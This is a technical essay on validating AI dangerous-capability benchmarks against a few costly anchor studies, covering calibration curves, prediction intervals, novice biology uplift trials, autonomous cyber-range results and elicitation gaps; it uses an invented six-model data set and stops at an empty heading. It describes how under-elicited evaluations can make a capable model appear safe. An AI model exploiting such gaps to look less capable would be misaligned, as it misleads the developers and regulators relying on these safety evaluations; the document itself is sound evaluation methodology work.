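# Validating AI capability benchmarks against a few expensive anchor studies

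## What a few anchor studies are asked to prove

Before a new AI model is released, developers and government testing institutes check it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Most of these checks are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks, such as virology exam questions or small hacking puzzles. Benchmarks are cheap enough for a developer to run on every model and every revision. Realistic tests cost far more. In a laboratory trial, novices attempt a procedure with or without the model's help. In a network exercise, the model must carry out a whole attack, from first entry to final damage. Only a few models have gone through such tests.

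A *proxy* is a cheap measurement, usually a benchmark score, used in place of an outcome that is expensive to measure. An *anchor study* is an expensive, realistic test of the capability of concern, run on a model that also has proxy scores. The *anchor outcome* is the study's result, expressed as one number with its uncertainty. If several models have both proxy scores and anchor outcomes, an analyst can estimate how the two are related and then predict the anchor outcome of a model that has only proxy scores.

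### Why developers argue from proxies

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it is too weak to do the harm in question, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the nuclear and railway industries use to show that a system's risk is acceptable. In its example scenario, the model helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Because this is hard to test directly, the paper substitutes a claim about capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The claim is that if the model scores below the apprentice on the puzzles, it cannot provide that help in reality either.

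They accept puzzles as a replacement for the real attack if the puzzles resemble steps that the attack requires, or if scores on them otherwise predict success in it. Resemblance is enough while models fail nearly all the puzzles. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard argument, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) designs tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out the harmful plan, and the developer shows that the model still fails them after training aimed at those tasks. This argument stops working once models solve a good part of the puzzles. Solving half of them doesn't show whether a model can take down a power grid, so the developer now needs to know what that score implies about success in the real attack.

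In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would rely on such inability claims, and that arguments about safeguards would replace them as models crossed capability thresholds. The inability claims still worth disputing are about models near a threshold, where there is little margin for error.

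Developers also argue from proxies because they have little time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) points out that a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how evaluation is divided as a result, with a growing suite of automated evaluations for frequent releases and expert-led "deep dives" alongside them.

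Vaccaro and colleagues propose to connect the two by regression. Their outcome is uplift, *U*, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. They would fit

*U* ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

to past trials, where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the weight that the data give it. A new minor version of a model then gets a forecast from its benchmark scores alone, and the developer saves human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. This is an outline, without a worked fit, and their own survey of the field shows the obstacle. It lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, four of them with no stated sample size, and the tasks differ from one to the next. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human trials on chemical,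 biological, radiological and nuclear threats, has findings that run from no significant uplift to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy. A handful of comparable trials cannot pin down a long row of weights. That is the practical reason for first compressing the benchmarks into a single number and then estimating one slope.

### Predictive validity

The vocabulary for judging a proxy comes from psychology. In the basic study described by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), the investigator gives a test, independently measures the outcome of interest on the same subjects, and computes a correlation. Here the subjects are AI models, the test is a benchmark, and the independent measure is an anchor outcome. *Predictive validity* is how well the test score forecasts that outcome.

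Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish this from two other properties people often mean when they call a benchmark good. Content validity is how fully a benchmark covers its subject. A biology benchmark that omits the manual side of laboratory work, for example, has less of it. Construct validity is whether the score reflects the ability in the benchmark's name, such as "reasoning", rather than memory or familiarity with the format. They argue that predictive evidence matters most when a claim is about a measurable quantity other than the one measured, and that a score can be fit for that use even if nobody agrees on what ability lies behind it. An anchor outcome is such a quantity. They also quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This applies directly to safety claims, because a benchmark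 that is good for ranking models may still be unsuitable for showing that one of them is harmless.

Improving a benchmark's questions does not necessarily make its scores more predictive, so the scores still need to be checked against an outcome. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ran 23 open-weight models on four well-known tests of common sense, on cleaned or rephrased versions meant to remove known flaws, and on eight further tasks. The repaired versions predicted the further tasks no better than the originals. In the clearest case, scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a task about characters' false beliefs, while scores on its paraphrased successor had one of 0.35. The further tasks are themselves short multiple-choice tests, one with only 31 items, so these results don't show how well benchmarks predict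 capabilities involving weapons or network attacks.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that construct and predictive evidence disagreed. The study used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The four benchmarks of professional and agentic work formed no factor of their own, so by that test they measure nothing separate from general ability. Yet several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predicted scores on those four better than a single general index did. The margin was small (0.037 in mean squared error, with score variance set to 1), and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based methods instead of linear ones. These results are fairly reassuring for combining benchmarks into one capability score, although doing so loses some information. Zhu's prediction targets were again benchmarks rather than real-world outcomes.

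Few if any benchmarks have gone through construct validation, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), so a new benchmark that agrees with an old one may only be agreeing with something invalid. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that developers also rarely check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers tuned them to sound warm. The models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. An anchor study avoids the circularity of validating one benchmark against another because its outcome is not a benchmark.

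### The chain of inference

From benchmark results to a verdict on a new model, the reasoning goes through these steps:

1. **Benchmark scores.** The evaluator runs the new model on several benchmarks, with some choice of prompts, tools and number of attempts.
2. **Capability score.** A statistical procedure turns those results into the model's position on one common scale.
3. **Calibration curve.** From the models that have anchor studies, the evaluator has already fitted a relation between capability score and anchor outcome.
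4. **Predicted outcome.** The evaluator reads off the curve at the new model's capability score.
5. **Comparison.** The evaluator sets the prediction against the *harm threshold*, the anchor outcome at or above which a model counts as having the dangerous capability.

If the prediction falls below the harm threshold, the developer has initial support for an *inability claim*, that is, a claim that this model's outcome would fall below the threshold in a study nobody has run.

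Errors at one step carry over to the next. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes how validity erodes along chains of proxies. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. A calibration curve addresses part of this problem by using data to estimate how outcomes change with scores. But the curve is valid for a new model only if its scores relate to outcomes in the same way as those of the anchored models. A developer who has trained heavily on benchmark-like tasks may unintentionally break that condition.

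One objection to using numbers here comes from Goemans and colleagues, who kept their own risk threshold qualitative because tying evaluation results to a quantitative one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". But their threshold concerns risk in the world, whereas a harm threshold on an anchor outcome is more modest and refers only to a result in one defined exercise. How that result relates to actual harm remains a matter of judgement.

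### Six invented models

The data set below is invented and is the running example for every later step. Six models have capability scores from −5 to 5. Each attempted the same realistic exercise, and the anchor outcome is the share of steps the model completed.

| Capability score | Anchor outcome | Log-odds | Log-odds on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 9% | −2.35 | −2.50 | +0.15 |
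| −3 | 13% | −1.90 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 19% | −1.45 | −1.30 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.55 | −0.70 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 33% | −0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 72% | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 |

The *log-odds* of a share *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A share of 50% has log-odds 0, smaller shares have negative values and larger ones positive values. (The table's log-odds come from the unrounded shares.) A share must lie between 0 and 100%, but a straight line through the raw percentages would reach zero at a score of about −5.4, barely below the weakest model, and turn negative below that. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so a line through them always translates back into a possible share. Using log-odds is a choice of *link function*, the mathematical shape assumed for the curve, and it produces an S-shaped logistic curve.

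The *regression line* is the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. The arithmetic is short here because the capability scores average zero. The height of the line at score 0 is the average of the log-odds, −1. The slope is the sum of score times log-odds, 21, divided by the sum of the squared scores, 70, which gives 0.3. So:

log-odds = −1 + 0.3 × score

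Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of completing a step by about 1.35 (the exponential of 0.3).

A *residual* is the observed log-odds minus the line's value. The model at score 3 has the largest residual, because it completed fewer steps than the model at score 1 even though the line rises between them. The *residual standard deviation* summarises the scatter of the points around the line. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the squared residuals (0.63), divides by 4 (six points minus the two numbers already estimated from them), and takes the square root, which gives about 0.40 in log-odds. Some of this scatter is noise in the exercise, and some presumably reflects real differences between models that the capability score does not capture.

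### The curve and the next model

Two different uncertainties surround the line, and the inability claim depends on the larger of them. A *confidence interval for the curve* expresses doubt about where the true line runs, that is, about the average outcome of all models with a given capability score. A *prediction interval* expresses doubt about the outcome of one new model with that score. The new model will have a residual of its own, just as the six did. For a model at score *x* the standard errors in this data set are:

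- for the curve: 0.40 × √(1/6 + *x*²/70)
- for one new model: 0.40 × √(1 + 1/6 + *x*²/70)

The extra 1 under the second root represents the new model's own scatter. Adding anchor studies shrinks the other terms but not the 1. With a thousand studies, the confidence interval would have almost no width, but the new model's scatter would be undiminished.

For a hypothetical model with a score of 0, in the middle of the data, the line predicts 27%. With so few points, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to get a 95% interval. The confidence interval then runs from about 19% to 37%, and the prediction interval from about 10% to 55%. Quoting the narrower range for a particular model would be an error, and it is easy to make because plotting software often draws the confidence band by default. Both formulas assume that the scatter is roughly bell-shaped and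 has the same size at every score, and six points are too few to confirm this.

The prediction interval is that wide even with a strong correlation. In this data set, the line accounts for 91% of the variance in log-odds (*R*² = 0.91). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a far lower threshold for accepting a proxy task, an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25. In their appendix, they suggest a correlation of only 0.25, or an *R*² of about 0.06. With an *R*² of 0.25, knowing the proxy result reduces the typical prediction error by about 13%. That may justify further research on a proxy, but it would be a weak basis for telling a regulator that a model cannot do something.

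Suppose the harm threshold is 80% of steps, or 1.386 in log-odds, and two new models have benchmark results but no anchor studies. One has a capability score of 2, for which the line gives −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, or 40% of steps. The other has a score of 7, for which the line gives 1.1, or 75%. Both predictions are below 80%, so both models appear to pass.

For the candidate at 7, the margin is 0.29 in log-odds. The line underpredicted the strongest of the six anchored models by more than that. The candidate also lies outside the *anchored range*, the scores from −5 to 5 that the anchor studies cover, and none of the six models reached 80%. The candidate at 2 is in a much safer position, provided that the six outcomes and the capability scores are as reliable as they look in the table. The later steps test whether either candidate passes. They start with how an expensive study becomes a single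 number and end by replacing the line's one predicted value with a *prediction bound*, a limit that the new model's outcome should stay under with a stated probability.

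## Turning an expensive study into a usable anchor point

The worked data set gives each of its six models one percentage, but real studies have messier results. A laboratory trial gives success rates on several tasks for two groups of people, who may have used more than one model. A network exercise may consist of about ten attempts that stop at different points. Before fitting a line through such results, the analyst has to choose which number to use, decide which model it describes, and estimate how much it could have varied by chance.

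### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools.

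The five tasks together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but use non-pathogenic materials. Participants had to pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce virus particles and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each one came from.

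The study's preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks, from cell culture to virus production. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The *risk ratio*, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Outcome in the wet-lab trial | Risk ratio, AI group to internet group | 95% interval | One-sided P |
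|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks (main outcome) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 | 0.290 |

The first interval is so wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people per group. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. The upper limit of the interval is more informative, because the data fit poorly with a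 risk ratio above 2.62, though they are compatible with a ratio of 2.

Some secondary results favour the AI group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025, not adjusted for testing several tasks). In a model pooling all five tasks, the typical effect is about 1.4-fold, but the interval includes no effect.

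### Level of performance or uplift

An analyst who wants one number from this trial could use either the *level*, the success rate of people who had the models (5.2%), or the uplift over people who had none.

The case for uplift is that it isolates what the model contributed. If someone would have succeeded with a search engine anyway, the model did not cause the harm. Uplift is also less sensitive to the details of a particular study. After their trial ended, but before anyone knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the cut-off for successful virus production to a fifth of its original value because they had supplied too little plasmid (the circular DNA used to make the virus) for the original target to be realistic. A lower cut-off raises the success rate in both groups but may leave their ratio about the same. If a later trial used the original cut-off, an equally capable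 model would look weaker when judged only by the success rate of the people who used it.

Uplift is noisier, however. In log-odds, the standard error of a success rate is approximately

√(1/successes + 1/failures)

The standard error of the log odds is √(1/successes + 1/failures), which is 0.51 for 4 successes and 73 failures. Uplift is measured by the log odds ratio, which compares two groups, so its standard error also includes the internet group's 5 successes and 71 failures and rises to 0.69. Measuring uplift as precisely as the first group's log odds would take nearly twice as many people in each group.

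Ratios of success rates also have a ceiling. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if every participant with the model had succeeded. A harm threshold defined as "doubles the success rate" would be impossible to reach on that task. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, which is a reason to record uplift in log-odds.

A further problem is that the comparison group changes over time. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, about half of them in biology or cybersecurity. Several pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that AI is now built into ordinary tools. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which a slowly shifting reference point hides a large change in what people can do. Suppose 20%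 of novices succeed with today's model and 5% without it, a fourfold uplift. Years later, 30% succeed with a new model, but everyday software has raised the control group to 15%, so measured uplift has halved even though novices have become more capable.

When a model carries out a test alone, as in an autonomous network attack, the level is the natural outcome, and the worked data set uses it. For a human trial, it is safest to record the raw counts in both groups and the exact definition of success, because an analyst can calculate either outcome from them. A single calibration curve should use only one of the two outcomes, and the harm threshold has to be on the same scale.

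The analyst must also decide how much credit to give for partial progress. Few people finished the central tasks, but Hong and colleagues tracked how far each participant got and found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Their statistical model put the probability that AI access helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Progress measures yield more information per participant, but they can mislead. Someone who reaches step four of five has not made a virus, and an advantage in early steps may disappear at the hardest one. In virus production, 13.0% of the AI group and 13.2% of the internet group reached the intermediate milestone. The share of steps completed is a reasonable anchor outcome if every anchor study counts the same steps and the developer can say what share would be dangerous.

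### Whose result it is

Each point on a calibration curve pairs an outcome with a particular model's capability score. For the wet-lab trial, it is unclear which model's score to use, because participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them or consult several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), Google's Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Anthropic's Claude for 25.7%. The selection also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 becoming available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

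This is a sensible design for learning what a novice could do in the summer of 2025, because a real novice would also pick whatever seemed to work. But the 5.2% describes access to a changing set of models, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

An analyst who wants to use the trial anyway could assign it the capability score of the strongest available model. If people did most of their work with weaker ones, however, the curve will then link a high score to a poor outcome, and its predictions for later models will be too low. The worked data set shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 72% at score 5 had come from a trial in which a model scoring 5 was available but participants mainly used another one scoring 3. Moving that one point from 5 to 3 and refitting gives

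log-odds = −0.89 + 0.32 × score

The predicted outcome for the candidate at score 7 rises from 75% to 79%, just short of the 80% harm threshold, even though neither the candidate nor the measured outcomes have changed.

The trial can also overstate what a single model can do, because people who check one model's answer against another's may do better than they would with either alone. Fitting the curve under both assignments at least shows whether the choice changes the conclusion. Restricting the trial to one fixed model would avoid the problem but make the trial less like real use.

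A model can change while its name stays the same. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model, under the same name, began refusing more requests. The researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but the study then measures exposure to a changing system. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and classify only this one as specific to language models. The remedy they report is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed, identifiable version for the length of the study. For calibration, the benchmark scores have to come from that same version.

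### Two studies of novices that disagree

The wet-lab trial appears to contradict another study of novices using models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices written, multiple-choice and coding problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

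Novices with AI averaged 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical virology problems, compared with 0.051 for novices with only the internet and 0.222 for human experts without AI. The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" across all the tasks, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy was just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so that novices managed without AI.

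The analyst has to put the two studies on the same scale before comparing them. The odds ratio for the main outcome of the wet-lab trial is 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The two studies' intervals barely overlap, and their estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart. Chance could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Different starting points don't explain the gap, since the groups without AI succeeded about 5% of the time in one study and 6.6% in the other.

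The more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. In the computer-based study, participants could often finish a task by submitting a model's answer. In the laboratory, they still had to act on that answer and keep cells alive for weeks. Both groups in the wet-lab trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Models also made mistakes that a novice had little chance of noticing. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but because models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, they arrived at the correct materials at about the same rate as people without AI.

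Participants' trouble getting useful answers from the models probably contributed in both studies. On a molecular biology test in the computer-based study, the best model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with AI averaged 0.253.

The choice of tasks also mattered within the computer-based study. On a long virology design problem, novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Everyone had received the scientific paper that contained the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the task into reading a paper rather than finding it. If the comparison group has a good enough resource, a study can fail to show a model's contribution. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

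The two results should not go on the same calibration curve. The models involved are about equally strong, so the results would have nearly the same capability score but very different outcomes, and a fitted line would run between them and match neither. The wet-lab result is also the better anchor. Much of the computer-based study consists of people answering benchmark questions with a model's help, so its outcomes should follow the model's own benchmark scores fairly closely. That agreement would be little evidence about laboratory work.

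### How much ten attempts can tell

Cyber exercises avoid many of these difficulties because the model acts alone and the evaluator can repeat the test without recruiting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for these exercises. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

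The obvious anchor outcome is 30%, but ten attempts give a very imprecise estimate. An *exact interval* quantifies this uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. Its lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more successes in 10 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%.

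By May the result had changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. AISI attributes the stronger results to the new checkpoint and warns that a model's capability can jump without a new release.

The counts from this range alone cannot establish that. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least as large as 3 against 6 would occur about 37% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence, since the earlier version could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. An analyst should still record a separate anchor for each checkpoint, because they are different systems, but should not treat the gap between them as precisely known.

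The table sets these results beside two from the AI group of the wet-lab trial. The standard errors follow the formula given earlier.

| Anchor | Successes | Rate, with exact 95% interval | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 30% (7–65%) | −0.85 | 0.69 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 60% (26–88%) | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 30% (7–65%) | −0.85 | 0.69 |
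| Wet-lab trial, three central tasks | 4 of 77 | 5% (1–13%) | −2.90 | 0.51 |
| Wet-lab trial, cell culture | 53 of 77 | 69% (57–79%) | 0.79 | 0.25 |

Eight weeks of laboratory work by 77 people gave a success rate for the central tasks that was only slightly more precise, in log-odds, than the one from ten runs on a network range. The standard error depends mainly on the number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller, and the central laboratory tasks had only four successes. Cell culture had plenty of both, so its result was much more precise even though the same people did the work. An anchor study is therefore most informative when the model succeeds about half the time, which is hard to arrange when the developer hopes the model lacks the capability.

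In the worked data set, the points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.40. If each of the six outcomes had been measured with ten attempts, sampling error alone would typically have produced a scatter of at least 0.63, so the invented exercises must have been more precise. To reach a standard error of 0.40, a study needs about 25 attempts if the true success rate is 50%, and about 70 if it is 10%.

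The later steps use these standard errors to separate measurement noise from real differences between models. Without them, an analyst has to treat all of the scatter in the outcomes as real. Suppose each outcome in the worked data set had a standard error of 0.3. The total variance is 0.16 (0.40 squared), and because variances add, noise would account for 0.09 of it. The remaining 0.07 would reflect real differences, with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

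A result of 0 in 10 looks like proof of inability when written as 0%, but its exact confidence interval extends to 31%. Its log-odds are also minus infinity, so it is better to store the count than the percentage. A suitable fitting method can use "0 of 10" directly.

### Counting steps and counting attempts

In the April evaluation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", or 69%. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Ten attempts contain 320 steps, and if those steps were independent, the standard error of the 69% would be about 2.6 percentage points.

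The steps within an attempt aren't independent, because each depends on earlier ones. An attempt that gets stuck at step 12 may never reach the next twenty. The analyst should therefore calculate the share of steps completed in each attempt and use the variation between attempts. If the ten shares had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error would be about 8 points and the 95% interval about 18 points either side. That is more than three times as wide as the interval calculated by treating steps as independent, though still narrower than the interval for full completions.

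The number of attempts and the token budget also differ between models in the April evaluation. AISI ran the newest models ten times with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, some others only five times at that budget, and two older ones only up to 10 million tokens. Scores were still rising with budget at 100 million tokens. An anchor outcome for this range is therefore incomplete without its token budget, because comparing a 10-million-token result with a 100-million-token one would confuse a difference in budget with a difference in capability.

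Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, examine the extreme case of long, realistic tasks that evaluators run only once or a few times. They warn that results can vary more between runs than between the systems being compared, and they treat such tests as evidence of what a system can do rather than as a way to rank systems. A single success is evidence that the capability exists, but it is almost useless as an anchor outcome because the exact 95% interval for the success rate after 1 success in 1 attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

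One recommendation is to report success relative to effort, for example as the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten attempts, it is about 97% if *p* is 30%, and about 50% if *p* is 7%, the lower end of the interval. Which figure belongs on the curve depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry unnoticed cares about the best of many attempts, while one facing an alert defender may get only one attempt.

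### Errors outside the interval

The intervals above cover only chance variation within each study, not the difference between the study and the situation it represents. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In the wet-lab trial, participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they performed the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Both designs make success easier than it would be in reality, so their results err toward overstating real harm.

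Other gaps could cause a study to miss a danger. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can only study a misuse scenario by restricting it to a particular pathway, so finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, and the students who stand in for them have different motives and may give up sooner. In the wet-lab trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks.

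Members of a control group may also use AI in secret, which shrinks the measured uplift. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study assistance, and leaving them out did not change the trial's conclusions. Participants always know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try.

The interviews identify these threats but don't measure their size, so an analyst cannot use a formula to include the resulting errors in a standard error. The interviews are also not fully independent of the wet-lab trial, because two of the trial's researchers co-wrote the interview study. The analyst can, however, keep the design the same across anchor studies. A bias that is equal in every study, in log-odds, shifts the calibration curve up or down without changing its slope. If the control group, the success criterion or the participants'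 experience changes along with the model, the slope will be wrong, and six or seven anchor points are too few to reveal the error.

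## Matching how models are elicited in benchmarks and in anchor studies

Benchmark scores are biased, as anchor outcomes are, and many of the biases come from *elicitation* (the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out a model's capabilities). A developer might benchmark the public version of a model with a plain prompt and a small budget, then spend a week engineering the same model's setup before a network exercise. The capability score and the anchor outcome would then measure the model under different conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

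### How the set-ups come to differ

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool raised scores by over 10%.

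Token budgets differ by orders of magnitude. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and about a million on FrontierMath. The 32-step network range described earlier allows 100 million per attempt. The rules for submitting answers vary too. In the paper's own experiments, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other only that it had been saved. Correctness feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Whether an attacker would get such feedback depends on the task, since a failed login is obvious immediately but a failing cell culture can take days to die.

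Safeguards cause a mismatch when they are on in one measurement and off in the other. The models in the wet-lab trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. If the benchmark scores paired with that trial came from a filtered version, and the evaluator counted refusals as failures, the scores would be too low. Developers can supply both versions, as OpenAI did when it gave METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Likewise, if a red team fine-tunes the model on harmful tasks before the anchor study, the benchmark scores should come from the fine-tuned version.

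Human help is common in long exercises and rare in benchmarks, because nobody can supervise hundreds of short tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were. They defend using such help to get past obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested, but warn that if the help isn't documented, the results overstate what the agent did alone. Anchor studies that allow help need to record it so that later studies can allow the same amount.

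### What the gap does to the calibration curve

The *elicitation gap* is the capability score a model would have earned under the anchor study's set-up minus the score it earned under the benchmark's. A gap of 1.5 means the model scored 1.5 points lower under the benchmark's set-up than it would have under the anchor study's.

If the gap is the same for every model, it does no damage. Suppose all six models in the worked data set would have scored 1.5 points higher with better elicitation. Refitting with the higher scores gives

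log-odds = −1.45 + 0.3 × score

The candidate measured at 7 would also move to 8.5, and its prediction would still be 75% (−1.45 + 2.55 = 1.1). A constant gap changes only the intercept of the calibration curve, and a gap that grows in proportion to the score changes only the slope. Neither changes the predictions, as long as the candidate's gap follows the same pattern as the anchored models'.

A gap that varies randomly from model to model adds scatter. With a slope of 0.3, gaps with a standard deviation of 1 point add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, which accounts for more than half of the residual variance in the worked data set. This makes predictions less precise but doesn't bias them towards safety or danger.

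The unsafe situation is a candidate that evaluators have elicited less well than the anchored models. Suppose the six anchored models have no gap, and the candidate measured at 7 is under-elicited by 1.5 points. Its proper place on the curve is 8.5:

−1 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 1.55

This is 82% of steps instead of 75%, which is above the 80% harm threshold. The line reaches 80% at a score of about 7.95, so a gap of 0.95 points is enough to change the verdict. The other candidate scored 2, so its verdict would change only if the gap were almost six points.

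The six anchor outcomes cannot reveal this error. An anchored model with a large gap appears as a point above the line, but the candidate has no anchor outcome, so it has no residual. The error is also likely in practice, because the candidate is usually the newest model. Evaluators have had the least time to learn how it behaves, and they built their scaffold around older models. If they elicit the candidate *better* than the anchored models, the prediction is too high, which is a safe mistake for an inability claim.

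### One model, two harnesses

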